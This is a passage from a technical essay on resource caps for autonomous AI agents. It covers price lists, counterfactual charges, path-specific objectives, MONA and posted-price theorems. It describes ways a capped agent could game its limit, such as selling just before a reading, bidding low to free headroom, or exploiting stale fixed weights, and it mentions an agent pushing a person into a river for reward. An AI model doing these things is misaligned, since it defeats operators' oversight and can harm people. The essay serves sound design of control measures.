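The operator can at least choose the baseline in advance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action compared with a safe default. For a trade, the default is a "paper trade", which the agent records but does not carry out. A contract fixes the defaults beforehand, so nobody can choose them afterwards to reduce the charge. The comparison still needs a simulator, a causal model or estimates from past behaviour. Chen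 also stresses that the charge is not unique, because it depends on five choices, including the default and an assumption about what the agent does next.

Chen's system also deducts a deliberately high estimate of each charge from the agent's budget. An operator who did the same would use the top of the range for the counterfactual price, $10 in the case above, and accept that the cap would sometimes be too strict.

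### Removing the incentive to move prices

An operator could leave the price list as it is and train the agent to have no reason to influence it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) present a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately.

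Their analysis uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action to that thing and on to its reward. For a capped agent, one such chain runs from a sale to the market price, then to headroom, then to the reward for extra work. Setting prices independently of the agent removes the arrow from its actions to the price list. Farquhar and colleagues instead cut the chain in the reward calculation and leave the real world unchanged. During training, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part of the world had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

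In their simplest test, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because the method calculates its reward as if the person had stayed put. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path.

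They suggest three ways for the designer to choose the default behaviour, and each resembles an option for a price list. Holding the delicate part at a recorded value is like using a fixed list. Assuming a rule for how it normally changes is like using a list with scheduled updates. Simulating the world under a trustworthy default policy amounts to using a counterfactual price. The simulation is the most principled option but also the most demanding, because experiments alone cannot generally identify these effects over more than one time step.

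For a capped agent, training of this kind would calculate the reward as if a sale had not changed the agent's headroom, so it would no longer favour selling just before a reading. But the agent could still move prices by accident. For example, selling processor-hours it no longer needs would lower their price. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles to users, whose tastes shift toward whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change tastes slowed the shift but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some shift.

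*MONA* (2025) limits incentives differently, by training an agent to pursue only each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of it. The paper proves that the agent then has no incentive to control later states of the world. Such an agent would not sell now to gain headroom under the cap later, unless the overseer approved of such sales.

### Theorems about prices that nobody can manipulate

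Economists have proved that in some settings, a price that no trader can manipulate has to be fixed in advance. The simplest case has one seller, one buyer and one item, and neither person knows what the item is worth to the other. A third party announces a *posted price* beforehand, and the two trade only if both agree. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only arrangement in which each trader has a strategy that is best whatever the other does.

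Suppose instead that the price is halfway between what the two say the item is worth to them. If it is worth $4 to the seller and $10 to the buyer, the price is $7 when both are honest, but the buyer can lower it to $5 by claiming a value of $6. To prevent this, the price the buyer pays must not depend on what the buyer says, and by the same argument, the price the seller receives must not depend on what the seller says. Since the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, the price cannot depend on what either of them says. Some worthwhile trades then do not happen. For example, at a posted price of $7, a buyer who values the item at $6 will not buy it from a seller who values it at $4.

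*Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extended the result to several goods. In its setting, a third party must choose a basic bundle, such as ten processor-hours and one software licence, and set its price. The traders may exchange only certain multiples of that bundle. Each says how many bundles they want, and they trade the smaller number.

Hagen and Hernando-Veciana note that a separate posted price for each good also works if the value of each good to a trader does not depend on which other goods the trader has. This exception does not cover resources that are more useful together, like a program and the computing cluster it runs on.

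With more than two participants, the price can respond to information, but only from those who don't trade. In *Robust double auction mechanisms*, Yoon (2021) gives an example with one seller and two buyers, where the price is the lower of the buyers' stated values. If the seller's value is $3 and the buyers' values are $7 and $5, the first buyer gets the item for $5. Neither the seller nor the first buyer can change that price to their advantage. The second buyer could lower it to $4 by stating a value of $4, but has no reason to, since they get nothing and pay nothing either way.

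A capped agent in the second buyer's place would have a reason to bid lower. If it already held 1,000 units and the operator valued them at this price, bidding $4 instead of $5 would free $1,000 of headroom at no cost. A rule can therefore be strategy-proof in the economists' sense and still be easy for a capped agent to manipulate, because the theorems assume that people care only about their own trades and payments. Yoon considers an extra condition, *non-bossiness*, under which nobody can change other people's trades or payments without changing their own. With that condition and two milder ones, the price again has to be fixed in advance.

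Under Jackson and Barbera's strategy-proof rules, people trade in preset proportions. Jackson and Barbera proved that the number of proportions a rule can allow is finite and grows linearly with the number of traders. These rules remain inefficient however large the economy becomes, whereas the gain from manipulating competitive prices can shrink as the market grows.

These theorems do not show that a cap needs fixed prices, because they require a rule that *no* trader can manipulate, and a cap has to withstand only one agent and its copies. A price list may therefore use everyone else's information, provided the agent did not influence it. If many capped agents trade in the same market, each needs a list that excludes its own influence, which leaves less independent information for each list.

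Using a price list for a cap does not prevent trades either. In the theorems, trades are lost because people have to trade at the posted price, but the operator of a cap uses the list only to count what the agent holds. Everyone can still trade at whatever price they like.

The conflict between using someone's information and denying them influence does carry over. If only the agent knows that its dataset contains serious errors, using its report to set the list price gives the agent influence over that price, but ignoring the report leaves the dataset wrongly valued until somebody else finds the errors.

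### Independence, current prices and coverage

An operator wants a price list that is independent of the agent, matches current market prices so that exchanges leave the total unchanged, and covers every resource the agent may hold. No list can have all three properties if the agent can move the market price of even one of those resources.

If an agent can change the market price of a resource, a price list that is independent of the agent cannot both cover every resource and always match the market. Suppose processor time trades at $10 if the agent does nothing and at $9 if it sells. A list that always matches the market must show $10 in the first case and $9 in the second, so the list depends on what the agent does. To keep the list independent, the operator can either hold the price at $10, which won't match the market after a sale, or remove processor time, which leaves the list incomplete.

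| Price list | Independent of the agent? | Matches current prices? | Covers every resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest market prices | No | Yes | Only traded resources |
| Latest prices, deep markets only | Nearly | Yes | No |
| Fixed list | Yes | Less and less over time | Yes, with chosen weights |
| Monthly copy of market prices | No | Roughly | Only traded resources |
| Other people's trades | Partly | Mostly | Only what others trade |
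| Counterfactual prices | Yes, if the model is right | Except for the agent's own effect | Only where a model exists |

In principle, counterfactual prices come closest to matching current market prices, since they differ only by the agent's effect. But they depend on a model that is least reliable in thin markets, where the agent's effect is largest. A resource that nobody trades has no current price to match, so a fixed weight for it reflects the operator's judgement of its value.

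The conflict is a matter of degree, and an operator can treat resources differently. It could use market prices for resources from deep markets and fixed weights for the rest. On its own this does not improve the worst case, because the agent could put the whole cap into whichever fixed weight is most out of date. A separate limit of S dollars on the resources with fixed weights would reduce the maximum market value from RB to

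(B − S) + RS

With B at $10,000, S at $2,000 and R at 3, the agent could hold at most $14,000 instead of $30,000, apart from any influence it has on prices in the deep markets.

The operator could also count each resource at its list price or its market price, whichever is higher. Suppose the agent with 1,000 units holds a resource with a list price of $8 and a market price of $10. A $10,000 cap normally limits it to 1,000 units. The agent can raise that limit to 1,250 units by pushing the market price down to $8, but it cannot raise the limit further by manipulating the market. If a new source of supply later lowers the market price to $5, the rule still counts each unit at $8, so the agent can hold only 1,250 units, worth $6,250 at the market price. The operator cannot copy the lower price into the list without giving the agent a way to influence the list price.
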